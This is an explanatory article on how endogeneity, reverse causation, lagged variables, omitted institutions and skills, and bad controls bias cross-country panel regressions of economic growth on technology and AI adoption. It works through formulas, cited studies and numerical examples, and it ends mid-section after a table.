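# Endogeneity and omitted variables in cross-country panel regressions of growth on technology

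## What does a cross-country growth regression on technology estimate?

A cross-country growth regression is a statistical comparison of many countries that relates how fast each economy grew to features such as its starting income, schooling, investment and technology. Economists have run these regressions since the 1980s to study why some countries grow faster than others, and they now run them to ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) raises national growth. Most recent studies use a cross-country panel, which is data on the same countries in several periods. The main result is usually a single number, the extra growth associated with an extra unit of technology.

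Suppose two countries have the same income per person, but 30 percent of firms use AI in the first and 10 percent do in the second. Over the next five years, the first grows by 3 percent a year and the second by 2 percent. Dividing the gap in growth (1 percentage point) by the gap in AI use (20 points) gives 0.05 percentage points of growth for each point of AI use. This correctly describes the difference between the two countries, but it may be badly wrong as a measure of AI's effect on growth. Firms in the first country may have bought AI because they expected a boom, or the country may have better universities, which increased both AI use and growth. The four numbers are equally consistent with either explanation and with AI having caused the faster growth. A cross-country regression repeats the calculation over a hundred or so countries and adjusts for some of the other differences between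 them.

### The equation

Durlauf, Johnson and Temple (2004), in *Growth Econometrics*, a long survey of the field, give a general panel equation for growth. With technology written as a separate term, it looks like this:

gᵢₜ = −λ ln yᵢₜ₋₁ + βTᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + αᵢ + μₜ + εᵢₜ

- gᵢₜ is the annual growth of country i in period t, measured as the change in the natural logarithm of income per person. A log change of 0.02 is about 2 percent.
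- yᵢₜ₋₁ is income per person in the previous period, and λ is the convergence rate. If λ is positive, poorer countries grow faster than richer ones that are otherwise alike.
- Tᵢₜ is the technology indicator, a country-level measure of technology such as broadband lines or AI patents, and β is its coefficient.
- Xᵢₜ stands for the controls, such as schooling, investment and trade, and γ for their coefficients.
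- αᵢ is the country fixed effect, a separate constant for each country, which removes all its differences that do not change over time.
- μₜ is the year effect, a separate constant for each period, which removes whatever affects all countries equally, such as a world recession.
- εᵢₜ is the error term: every cause of growth that the other terms leave out.

The coefficient β is the difference in annual growth associated with one more unit of technology, holding the other terms constant. Its standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance from one sample to another, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. For example, Barro (1989) used data on 98 countries between 1960 and 1985 and estimated a coefficient on starting income of −0.0075, with a standard error of 0.0012. Income was in thousands of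 dollars, so a country that started 1,000 dollars richer grew 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

A rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent is one percentage point, or 50 percent of the original rate. Interpreting a coefficient also depends on the units of the growth variable, which differ between two studies of AI patents. Gonzales (2023), in *Implications of AI innovation on economic growth*, measured growth in percent, and the first regression in the results table has a coefficient of 0.223 (standard error 0.086) on the logarithm of AI patents per million people. Doubling a quantity adds 0.69 to its logarithm, so a doubling of AI patents goes with about 0.15 percentage points of annual growth. Venturini (2025), in *Generative AI and Income Growth*, measured growth as a log change and found a coefficient of 0.009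 (standard error 0.004) on the logarithm of the accumulated stock of AI patents per person. Although this coefficient is far smaller, a doubling of the stock goes with 0.6 percentage points of growth, four times as much. Venturini misreads another coefficient, 0.002, as 0.002 percentage points, when in log units it means 0.2 percentage points.

### How technology got into the equation

The first regressions of this kind date from the 1980s, but *Economic Growth in a Cross Section of Countries* (Barro, 1991) made the form standard. Across its 98 countries, starting income had almost no correlation with later growth (0.09 in the working-paper version). Once Barro held school enrolment and some other variables constant, the correlation became −0.74. Researchers then began searching for further controls. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues (2004) later tested 67 candidate variables and judged 18 of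 them robustly related to growth.

In *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992) derived the regression from the Solow model, in which saving and population growth determine how rich a country eventually becomes, and added education. They assumed that technology advances at the same rate everywhere, and they put differences in its starting level into the error term, together with climate, resources and institutions. Their estimates are right only if everything in the error term is unrelated to how much a country saves and how fast its population grows.

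Islam (1995), in *Growth Empirics*, doubted that saving is unrelated to unmeasured differences between countries, since institutions and technology surely affect how much people save. He split 1960–1985 into five-year spans, long enough to smooth out most of the business cycle, and gave each of 96 countries its own constant. The estimated convergence rate rose from about 0.6 to 4.7 percent a year. A country needs about 125 years to close half the distance to its long-run path at the first rate, and about 15 at the second. The treatment of unmeasured country differences can therefore change a growth regression's main estimate severalfold.

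Researchers then began to measure technology directly and use it as a regressor. They started with telephones, moved on to computers, internet use and broadband, then to patents and now to AI. *Can Artificial Intelligence Drive Sustainable Growth?* (2026) is a recent example that uses annual data for the G7 countries, China and South Korea up to 2025.

### What counts as technology

These indicators measure different things. Broadband lines and the share of firms that use AI measure adoption. Patents measure invention, which is much more concentrated. Only 55 of the 181 countries in Venturini's sample had any AI patents, though people use AI in many more. Readiness indices combine judgements about skills, infrastructure and government into one score. Gonzales considered one that the consultancy Oxford Insights has published since 2017, but rejected it because it covered too few years. Investment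 is another possible indicator, but much of the spending on computing and software is not on AI.

Two counts of AI patents can disagree about which country leads. Gonzales searched a worldwide database for terms such as "machine learning" and counted about 850,000 Chinese AI patents for 1970–2019, against 260,000 American ones. Venturini used applications to the United States patent office, sorted by technical class. The United States is far ahead in that data, partly because inventors tend to file at home. A regression on either series estimates the growth associated with that series, so whether the result applies to "AI" depends on how well the series tracks the technology a reader has in mind.

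### The effect sought, and the gap

Governments and investors want to know how much growth a country would gain if only its technology changed. If gᵢₜ(T) is the growth country i would have in period t with technology at level T, the causal effect of one more unit of technology is gᵢₜ(T+1) − gᵢₜ(T). Nobody can observe both terms, because a country has only one level of technology at a time. The regression therefore uses other countries, or the same country in other years, in place of the unobserved term.

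If AI leads firms to invest more, the growth from that investment is part of AI's effect. Gonzales controls for investment growth, so the coefficient on AI patents leaves that part out. The effect may also differ between countries, but the regression estimates a single β for all of them. Durlauf and colleagues cite the economist Arnold Harberger, who asked what Thailand, Zimbabwe, Greece and Bolivia have in common that would justify putting them in one regression. The AI data give some evidence that the effect differs. When Venturini split the sample at median income, the coefficient on AI patents was 0.033 in the poorer half and 0.004, indistinguishable from zero, in the richer half.

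The larger problem is endogeneity: a correlation between the technology indicator and the unobserved causes of growth in εᵢₜ. It opens a gap between the estimated β and the causal effect, and a larger sample of the same kind does not close that gap. It only shrinks the standard error around the wrong number. Endogeneity has three main sources:

- Reverse causation: growth, or expected growth, raises technology adoption.
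- Omitted variables: a cause of growth that is correlated with technology, such as good institutions, is missing from the regression, and β absorbs part of its effect.
- Measurement error: the indicator departs from the technology it stands for, and the discrepancy ends up in the error term.

Some economists think these problems invalidate the whole approach. Others, including Mankiw, accept that reliable causal claims are almost impossible here but still use the correlations to rule out some hypotheses. Durlauf and colleagues give the example of corruption. A negative correlation with growth does not prove that fighting corruption would raise growth, but it does make it harder to maintain that corruption is good for an economy. That seems a fair use of the method, though a much more modest one than estimating AI's contribution to growth.

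### Faster growth or a one-time gain

Suppose now that endogeneity is not a problem, so the 0.05 from the two-country example is causal. If a country raises the share of firms using AI from 10 to 20 percent and keeps it there, how much richer it becomes depends on whether T in the equation is the level of AI use or the change in it since the year before.

If T is the level, growth is 0.5 percentage points higher in every year that use stays at 20 percent. This is a growth effect. If T is the change, growth is 0.5 points higher in the year of the rise and then returns to normal, which leaves a level effect, a one-time gain in income. After ten years the country is 5.1 percent richer in the first case and 0.5 percent richer in the second. (In practice the two regressions would yield different coefficients; the example keeps them equal to isolate the choice.)

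In the first case, the term for last period's income, −λ ln yᵢₜ₋₁, lowers the country's growth as it gets richer, and the extra growth disappears once the gain in log income reaches 0.005/λ. A regression on the level of technology therefore implies permanently faster growth only if λ is zero. The table uses two other values of λ: 0.02, which is typical of regressions on a single long period, and 0.087, from Venturini's regression on AI patents.

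| Technology term | Extra income after 10 years | After 50 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in AI use, λ = 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Level of AI use, λ = 0 | 5.1% | 28% | no limit |
| Level of AI use, λ = 0.02 | 4.7% | 17% | 28% |
| Level of AI use, λ = 0.087 | 3.5% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Over a decade, the choice between level and change matters most. Over fifty years, the convergence rate also matters a great deal, and few authors who report a "growth effect" of technology work out how much. Venturini's other specification multiplies an indicator for AI-patenting countries by a time trend, so their growth advantage widens by 0.2 percentage points every year, other things equal.

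The choice should come from theory. In the Solow model, a country's saving or schooling changes how rich it becomes but not how fast it grows in the long run. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) argued that treating education as another input might misstate its role, so they let its level affect productivity directly. Gonzales does something similar for AI, with a model in which each unit of research adds a fixed percentage to the stock of knowledge. Under that assumption, steady research produces steady growth, so the effect on growth is permanent. If new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, the same research effort yields less and less growth.

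Some evidence counts against taking permanent growth effects literally. As Durlauf and colleagues report, the economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that investment rates had trended upwards in many rich countries while growth had not, which counts against any simple theory in which more investment permanently raises growth. The same objection applies to technology. AI patents have multiplied since the 1970s, yet average growth in Venturini's sample was 1.8 percent a year for 1991–2022 and 1.6 percent from 2010. Other forces may have held growth down. But year effects remove any trend that all countries share, so a panel regression that includes them cannot detect the mismatch. Durlauf and colleagues call the conditions for a true long-run growth effect "remarkably strict" and regard many theories that predict one as theories of large level effects.

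Some forecasts of AI's impact give a total gain over a period and others give a gain per year, though the numbers can look similar. Venturini cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add 0.9 to 1.1 percent to GDP over a decade, and business forecasts of 0.5 to 1 percentage points a year. If the yearly gains lasted ten years, they would add up to between 5 and 10 percent. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD study that uses a model of the world economy rather than a regression, reports gains in real income per person over the next decade. To compare a coefficient from a growth regression with any of these forecasts, a reader has to convert it to the same terms, taking the regression's convergence rate into account.

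## Does technology cause growth, or does growth cause technology adoption?

Technology can raise growth, but growth can also increase technology adoption. People with higher incomes buy more phones, computers and AI subscriptions. Firms buy equipment and software when orders are strong and postpone them in a recession. Governments collect more tax in good years and can spend some of it on broadband, research and public computing centres.

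Investors also build where they expect future growth. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five large American technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which for the first time is more than the companies' operating cash flow. Lenders and outside investors supply a growing share of the money, betting on demand that does not exist yet. Site choice also depends on power supply and grid connections, so not all of this spending follows a country's economic prospects.

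### The size of the bias

Two equations are enough to show what reverse causation does to an estimate. Let g be a country's growth and a its technology adoption, both measured as deviations from their averages:

g = βa + u

a = γg + v

Here β is the effect of technology on growth, which the researcher wants, and γ is the feedback from growth to adoption. The shock u stands for everything else that moves growth, such as a good harvest, and v for everything else that moves adoption, such as a cheaper undersea cable. The two shocks are independent, with variances σᵤ² and σᵥ². Substituting each equation into the other gives:

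a = (γu + v) / (1 − βγ)

g = (u + βv) / (1 − βγ)

A good harvest (u) therefore raises adoption as well as growth. Least squares, the standard regression method, estimates the slope as the covariance of a and g divided by the variance of a. The term (1 − βγ)² appears in both and cancels, which leaves:

estimate = (βσᵥ² + γσᵤ²) / (σᵥ² + γ²σᵤ²)

If γ is zero, the estimate equals β. If technology has no effect on growth (β = 0), γ is 0.5 and the two variances are equal, the estimate is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. With data on 100 countries, its standard error would be about 0.08, so the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.56 and exclude the true value, zero. With 10,000 observations, the interval would be a tenth as wide and still centred on 0.4.

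The formula is also a weighted average of β and 1/γ. When adoption shocks are large, growth causes little of the variation in adoption, and the estimate is close to β. When growth shocks are large, the estimate approaches 1/γ, the slope obtained by solving the feedback equation for growth.

| True effect β | Feedback γ | σᵥ² ÷ σᵤ² | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.12 |
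| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.08 |

The last row shows the opposite feedback. If stagnating economies automate more because they are short of workers, γ is negative, and a substantial benefit from technology can look like slight harm. Reverse causation usually exaggerates technology's effect, but researchers still have to justify the sign they assume for γ.

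### Income and the use of AI

The best recent evidence on what drives AI use across countries comes from *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures each country's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work current AI systems could speed up. A country's exposure is the average of its occupations' exposure scores, weighted by how many people work in each occupation. Among 141 countries, Luxembourg has the highest exposure (0.37) and Burundi the lowest (0.14).

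They then tested how well this measure predicts actual AI use, based on data from three companies. Anthropic publishes use of its chatbot Claude per working-age person, OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person, and Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use any of about twenty AI tools. Exposure alone explained 77 percent of the variation between countries in Claude use (on a logarithmic scale), 81 percent in the ChatGPT ranking and 61 percent in Microsoft's adoption rate.

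However, two older statistics, national income per person and the white-collar share of employment, together explain 93 percent of the variation in exposure. They also explain 86 percent of the variation in Claude use without exposure. When Murugan and colleagues added exposure to a regression that already included both, its coefficient fell from 10.6 to 0.06, with a standard error of about 2. The share of variation explained did not change for Claude or for Microsoft's data, and rose by 0.1 percentage points for ChatGPT.

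This is a comparison of countries at one time, so it does not prove that higher income causes AI use. Rich countries also have better internet access and more educated workers. But only 14 percent of the variation in Claude use is separate from income and the mix of jobs, so a growth regression that controls for both has to estimate AI's effect from that 14 percent. Exposure would also be hard to use as an instrument in such a regression, because it no longer predicts adoption.

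The same results give a rough idea of γ. In the regression on income alone, 1 percent more income per person goes with about 1.1 percent more Claude use. If that also held from year to year, growth would account for very little of the change in AI use, which has risen far faster than any economy. Suppose growth shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and other influences on AI use have one of 50 percent. With β at zero, the formula gives an estimate of 0.0017, so a doubling of AI use would appear to add 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. That is close to the 0.15 points that Gonzales found for a doubling of AI patents. The comparison is loose, because patents don't measure use and the 50 percent is a guess. But the effects in this literature are small enough that weak feedback from growth to AI use could produce one of similar size.

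### AI spending is part of GDP

AI is also linked to growth through the way statisticians measure output. Gross domestic product (GDP) is consumption plus investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. A new data centre counts as investment, so building it raises GDP in the year of construction, even if its computers never make a worker more productive. Imports are subtracted because the investment total includes foreign-made equipment, which is not domestic output.

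Suppose two economies would otherwise both grow by 2 percent, and one of them increases its data-centre spending by 1 percent of GDP, half of it on imported equipment. Leaving aside any knock-on effects, that economy grows by 2.5 percent. A regression of growth on the change in AI investment then has a slope of 0.5, which reflects the domestic share of the spending rather than any effect on productivity. The extra growth lasts only while spending is rising. If spending levels off, growth returns to 2 percent, and if it falls, growth temporarily drops below 2 percent.

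*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), attributes the surge in US data-centre investment to "current and expected future demand for AI services". Investment that responds to current demand is reverse causation, and investment that responds to expected demand is anticipation, although the demand is for AI in particular rather than for output in general. A Chinese press report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), gives its main figures. Plans for new data centres passed $1 trillion in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. In the paper's middle scenario, spending reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2 percent of GDP, and about half goes on imports.

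Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes a higher import share of 75 percent, with close to 90 percent for computers and about 10 percent for construction. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. When he put that increase into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, GDP was only about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. The simulation leaves out any gain in productivity, so all of this increase comes from spending. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brought the total to about 0.6 percent, because households spent more as their wealth grew.

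Imports also make the link unstable from quarter to quarter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates how much software, data centres, power facilities and computers added to US growth, net of imported computers and parts. As Axios reported in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the spending added 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the next quarter, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of all growth. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports roughly offset the contribution of AI-related investment, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). These calculations are approximate because the national accounts have no separate line for AI and the categories include ordinary office computers and software.

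A country's AI investment can be high while its firms use little AI, or low while they use a lot of it through data centres abroad. In the United States, the Census Bureau's survey finds that about 20 percent of firms use AI, while other surveys find 58 to 78 percent, according to 金融界's report on the Federal Reserve paper. More than 40 percent of workers use AI at work, but only about 10 percent do so every day. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Furman sees signs that AI has made a small contribution to productivity, but calls them debatable.

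In a cross-country panel, the United States would thus show increases in both AI investment and productivity growth, though on this evidence AI caused little of the rise in productivity. A researcher who measures technology by investment should at least subtract imports and compare the coefficient with the domestic share of the spending. Patents and AI use are not components of GDP, so the accounting link affects these measures only if the countries that patent or use the most AI also build the most data centres.

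### Does it help to use last year's technology?

Researchers often lag the technology variable, so that the regression relates this year's growth to last year's technology. This seems to rule out reverse causation, because this year's growth cannot have caused last year's adoption. *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect* (Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky, 2017) found 17 articles with lagged explanatory variables in six leading economics journals in 2014. Of these, 11 either cited endogeneity as the reason for the lag or gave no reason.

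The repair fails if shocks to growth persist. Go back to the example in which technology does nothing, γ is 0.5 and the variances are equal, and let a share φ of each year's growth shock carry over into the next year:

uₜ = φuₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where eₜ is the new part of the shock. A boom last year raised last year's adoption, and what remains of it is still raising growth this year. The regression of growth on last year's adoption gives:

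estimate = γφσᵤ² / (σᵥ² + γ²σᵤ²) = 0.4φ

If φ is 0.8, lagging reduces the false effect from 0.4 to 0.32. If φ is 0.2, the false effect falls to 0.08, so lagging helps when shocks fade quickly. AI construction is likely to be closer to the persistent case. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the US buildout will run beyond 2032, so a year of high spending will usually be followed by another.

Bellemare and colleagues derived a more general result, for an unobserved cause U that raises both technology and growth:

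gₜ = βaₜ + δUₜ + εₜ

aₜ = ρaₜ₋₁ + κUₜ + ηₜ

Uₜ = φUₜ₋₁ + νₜ

The coefficients δ and κ measure how strongly U affects growth and technology, ρ is the persistence of technology itself, and the last term in each line is random. In a large sample, the coefficient on last year's technology approaches:

βρ + φκ(βκ + δ)V(U) / [(1 − φρ)V(a)]

where V(U) and V(a) are the variances of U and a. Even without the second term, the result would be βρ and not β. If half of any difference in technology carries over to the next year, a lagged regression finds half the effect. Some researchers accept this as a cautious estimate, but it is cautious only if the second term is zero. That requires either that U has no effect on technology, in which case there was no problem to repair, or that U does not persist. Nobody can test for persistence in something they cannot observe.

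When technology has a real effect, lagging can increase the bias. Last year's U is related to this year's U, which raises growth both directly and by raising this year's technology. The formula implies that lagging increases the bias once φ exceeds δ/(βκ + δ). Bellemare and colleagues simulated panels of 100 units over 50 periods, with β = 2, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. With κ at 0.5, the lagged estimate had larger errors than the ordinary one when φ was above 0.5. With κ at 2, this happened when φ was above about 0.25. In further simulations where technology had no effect, the lagged regression nearly always found a statistically significant effect unless φ was small. They concluded that lagging is better than ignoring the problem only when both the endogeneity and the persistence are small.

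Reed (2015), in *On the Practice of Lagging Variables To Avoid Simultaneity*, similarly concluded that when variables affect each other in the same period, the lagged estimates remain biased however large the sample, and the significance tests are invalid.

There can still be a good theoretical reason for a lag, since new technologies often take years to raise productivity while firms retrain staff and reorganise work. If technology affects growth after exactly one period, growth affects technology immediately, and no unobserved factor affects both, a lagged regression estimates technology's effect correctly. Bellemare and colleagues propose a partial check, which is to include both this year's and last year's technology in the regression. A nonzero coefficient on this year's technology contradicts these assumptions, but a zero coefficient would not rule out a common cause.

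### When adoption anticipates growth

Persistence is not even necessary for the repair to fail. Suppose that growth shocks last only one year, but firms see next year's shock coming and adopt technology to prepare for it:

aₜ = γuₜ₊₁ + vₜ

As before, technology has no effect, γ is 0.5 and the variances are equal. With perfect foresight, a regression of growth on the same year's adoption gives the correct answer, zero. A regression on last year's adoption gives 0.4, so the lag creates the bias it was supposed to remove. Perfect foresight is an extreme assumption, but partial foresight creates a smaller bias of the same kind, and data-centre investors have a financial incentive to anticipate growth.

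Bellemare and colleagues discuss a similar problem in research on human trafficking, where decision-makers may also foresee changes that the researcher cannot observe. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied whether countries make trafficking a crime after the United States names them in an annual report, and they lagged their variables. They also asked whether the United States might choose to name countries that were about to change their laws anyway. If it did, being named would come before the new law without causing it, and lagging the variables would not solve the problem.

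A Granger test, which takes its name from the economist Clive Granger, is a more careful use of lags. The researcher predicts growth from its own past and checks whether past technology improves the prediction. In its simplest form, the regression is:

gₜ = c + θgₜ₋₁ + πaₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where c is a constant. If π differs from zero by more than chance would explain, technology is said to "Granger-cause" growth. The term for past growth is a real improvement. In the earlier example, where a share φ of each boom carried over, last year's growth already contains everything useful that last year's adoption could add, so π is zero and the test gives the right answer.

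However, the test detects only prediction, not causation. Weather forecasts help to predict rain, even for someone who knows how much it rained yesterday, but they do not cause it. The test can also miss a real effect. If technology raises output only in the year of adoption, and adoption in one year is unrelated to adoption in the next, π is zero even though β is not.

Researchers often run the test in both directions to find out which variable drives the other. In the example with foresight, past adoption predicts growth, with π equal to 0.4, but past growth does not predict adoption. A researcher would conclude from these results that technology drives growth and growth does not drive technology, which is the opposite of what happens in the example.

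## How do missing institutions and human capital bias the estimate?

Even if growth had no influence on technology adoption, a cross-country regression could give the wrong answer, because some national characteristics raise both. Economists worry most about institutions (the courts, regulators, property rights and public administration that firms depend on) and human capital (the knowledge and skill of the workforce). A country with honest courts and good schools would probably grow faster than others even without AI, and its firms also find AI easier to finance and use.

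### The omitted-variable formula

Let g be growth, T AI use and q the quality of institutions, all measured as deviations from their averages:

g = βT + δq + e

Here δ is the effect of institutions on growth when AI use is held constant, and e is unrelated to both T and q. A researcher without data on institutions has to regress g on T alone. To find out what that regression estimates, split q into a part that moves with AI use and a remainder r that does not:

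q = πT + r

The slope π only describes how institutions and AI use go together. It does not imply that AI improves institutions. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

g = (β + δπ)T + (δr + e)

The terms in the last bracket are unrelated to T, so least squares estimates β + δπ. The bias is δπ, where δ is the omitted factor's effect on growth and π is the slope from regressing that factor on technology. It disappears only if institutions have no effect on growth or no relationship with AI use.

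In a hypothetical example, each percentage point of AI use truly adds 0.02 points to annual growth, and institutions that are one standard deviation better add 0.5 points. AI use has a standard deviation of 10 points across countries, and its correlation with institutions is 0.85. The slope π from regressing institutions on AI use is therefore 0.85 × 1/10 = 0.085. A growth regression that omits institutions estimates the effect of AI use as 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.085 = 0.0625, about three times the true effect. A government relying on this estimate would expect a 20-point rise in AI use to add 1.25 points to annual growth, but it would add only 0.4.

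If several factors are missing, their biases add up, and some may be negative. Poorer countries have more room to catch up, which raises their growth, but they use less AI. If room to catch up also adds 0.5 points per standard deviation and has a correlation of −0.5 with AI use, leaving it out lowers the estimate by 0.025. That bias alone would turn a true effect of 0.02 into an estimate of −0.005. This is one reason to include starting income in a growth regression.

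When the regression includes other controls, π is the slope after accounting for them. If income explains most of the link between institutions and AI use, leaving out institutions biases the estimate less than one would expect from a correlation of 0.85.

### How closely AI use follows institutions

*Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact*, from the Milken Institute, an American think tank, reports a correlation of 0.85 between a country's score for institutions and the share of its businesses that have moved beyond basic uses of AI. The score is one of five categories in the Institute's index of how attractive countries are to investors. In Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom, which have some of the highest scores, about a fifth of firms have moved beyond basic uses, compared with about a tenth in Greece and Poland.

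The chart shows only about 18 countries, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is wide, roughly 0.64 to 0.94. Institutions were the strongest predictor among the five categories, and picking the strongest of several correlations tends to exaggerate it. The comparison does not control for income, and the data on AI come from a survey by the consultancy Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services. Even with a correlation of 0.64, though, the estimate in the example would be 0.052, more than twice the true value.

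The correlation is also specific to advanced use. For the share of firms that use any AI, the Milken Institute stresses access to finance, which could also affect growth and is therefore another possible omitted variable.

### Skills and management

Technology and human capital were linked before AI. Caselli and Coleman (2001), in *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion*, studied computer imports per worker between 1970 and 1990. Most countries had no computer industry, so imports were a reasonable measure of investment in computers. A one percentage point increase in the share of the labour force with more than primary education was associated with about 1 percent more computer investment per worker, and as much as 5 percent more among countries that exported no computers. These regressions controlled for income, investment, trade and the structure of the economy.

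Caselli and Coleman's evidence on institutions was weaker. In one of their samples, a one-point improvement on a ten-point index of property rights was associated with computer investment more than 10 percent higher, but the result did not hold when they added exports. They also acknowledge that almost none of their variables were significant once they included country fixed effects. Their results therefore come mainly from lasting differences between countries.

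Reverse causation is unlikely here, because computers were too rare before 1990 to have changed how many people finished school. It is harder to rule out for AI, so Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) measured each industry's skills and management before their sample begins. Their working paper for the Productivity Institute in Britain, *Artificial Intelligence*, relates these measures to AI adoption in 24 industries of 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. An industry with one standard deviation more organisational capital, which mostly reflects investment in management, had AI adoption 0.19 standard deviations higher. The figure for training and expertise in information technology was 0.22.

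Country fixed effects absorb national institutions in these regressions, so the results reflect differences between industries within a country. Adoption was lower where strict hiring and firing rules applied to industries with high staff turnover. Management, training and labour rules can all affect growth independently of AI, so omitting any of them could bias a regression.

### The productivity advantage of firms that use AI

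Firm-level data allow a more direct test, because researchers can add the missing factor and see how the coefficient on AI changes. In the OECD working paper *Digital Technology Diffusion in the Age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) compared turnover per worker in firms with and without AI, controlling for size, age and industry. AI users were significantly more productive in ten of 14 countries, with an advantage ranging from 7.7 percent in France to 31 percent in Belgium.

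They then added the share of other digital technologies that each firm used. Only two of the ten advantages remained significant, and both were much smaller. Digital firms are far more likely to use AI. In the Netherlands, a firm that used 10 percentage points more of the other technologies was about 7.5 points more likely to use AI. The first regression therefore attributed to AI much of what came with being a digital firm. Even with the controls, firms that analysed big data kept a productivity advantage in many countries.

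An earlier study of 11 countries found a similar pattern, according to a VoxEU column by its authors. Calvino (2026), in *AI, human capital and productivity*, thinks the likely explanation is selection, with competitive and digitally advanced firms taking up AI. French firms that develop their own AI are an exception. The earlier study's estimates predate the boom in generative AI, and the newer ones do not yet fully reflect it. Both sets are therefore a poor guide to the effects of current systems, but they show how large the bias from an omitted factor can be.

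### Why adding controls does not settle the matter

Researchers can measure institutions and skills and add them to the regression, but even with perfect measures, this makes the estimate less precise. In the invented example, institutions account for 72 percent of the variation in AI use, so the regression has to estimate AI's effect from the other 28 percent. If the remaining causes of growth have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard error with 100 countries is 0.019, almost as large as the true effect of 0.02. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 360 countries, more than exist.

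Real measures are far from perfect. Indices of institutions often rely on surveys and expert ratings. Statistics on schooling often miss differences in quality, which *Human Capital, the Structure of Production, and Growth* gives as a possible reason for mixed results on education and growth. An inaccurate control removes only part of the bias. If s is the share of an index's variation that reflects true institutional quality, and ρ is the correlation between true quality and AI use, the share of the bias that remains is:

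(1 − s) / (1 − sρ²)

This assumes that the errors in the index are random. With ρ at 0.85, the example gives:

| Accuracy of the index (s) | Bias that remains | Estimate (true effect 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.053 |
| 0.8 | 47% | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 29% | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.020 |

An index that is 80 percent accurate thus leaves the estimate at twice the true value. Researchers who report controlling for institutions have usually used an index that measures them imperfectly.

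Some controls are themselves results of technology, and economists call these bad controls. Gonzales's control for investment growth, for example, removes any growth that AI causes by increasing firms' investment. In the OECD data, a firm may have bought cloud computing to run AI. Controlling for its other digital technologies would then remove part of AI's effect, so the fall from ten significant advantages to two may overstate the role of selection.

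A bad control can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that growth depends only on the quality of government, and that skills are the sum of AI use and government quality, all in suitable units. If two countries have equal skills but one uses more AI, that country must have the worse government, so it grows more slowly. Controlling for skills therefore gives AI a coefficient of −1, although AI has no effect on growth. If AI use is unrelated to government quality, omitting the control gives the correct coefficient of zero.

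Measuring the controls before the technology arrives avoids this problem, though it misses later changes in schooling or government. Cette and colleagues did this for skills and management but not for the obstacles to adoption that firms reported each year. They warn that rising AI use could create shortages of skilled staff, which firms would report as an obstacle.

Researchers also have to decide which controls to include. Durlauf and colleagues count about as many proposed determinants of growth as there are countries with data. They warn that the usual standard errors, which assume the chosen model is correct, can greatly overstate precision.

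In 1992, Ross Levine and David Renelt tested how much the choice of control variables affects the results of growth regressions. They kept investment, starting income, secondary schooling and population growth in every regression, and tried each candidate variable alongside different combinations of up to three others. They called a result robust only if it kept its sign and stayed significant in every combination. Almost no results were robust, but the link between growth and investment was.

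Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought this test was too strict because one unusual regression could disqualify a variable. In 1997 he kept three variables fixed and ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 candidates, nearly two million in all. He examined the whole distribution of estimates rather than only the worst case. For 22 candidates, at least 95 percent of the distribution was on one side of zero.

Such searches can show that a coefficient on AI depends on an arbitrary choice of controls, but they can't establish that the coefficient is causal. All two million regressions omit any factor that nobody has measured, and a bad control may fit the data very well.

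### What a high R² can mean with 20 countries

Shin and Kang (2026), in *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity*, argue that AI raises productivity only where people have the skills to judge its output and combine it with their own knowledge. They gave each of 20 rich countries a skills score of 1, 2 or 3, based on school tests, university programmes that cross disciplines, and research collaboration. They related AI adoption by firms to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that measured labour and capital do not explain.

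AI adoption alone had an R² of 0.31, meaning that it accounted for 31 percent of the variation in productivity growth. With the skills score and an interaction term (AI adoption multiplied by the score), R² rose to 0.86. The abstract describes the 86 percent as if it belonged to the interaction, but most of it comes from the skills score. Refitting the regressions to the country data and three-point scores in the preprint gives:

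| Regression of productivity growth on | R² | Coefficient on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | 0.31 | 0.044 |
| Skills score | 0.74 | – |
| AI adoption and skills score | 0.82 | 0.023 |
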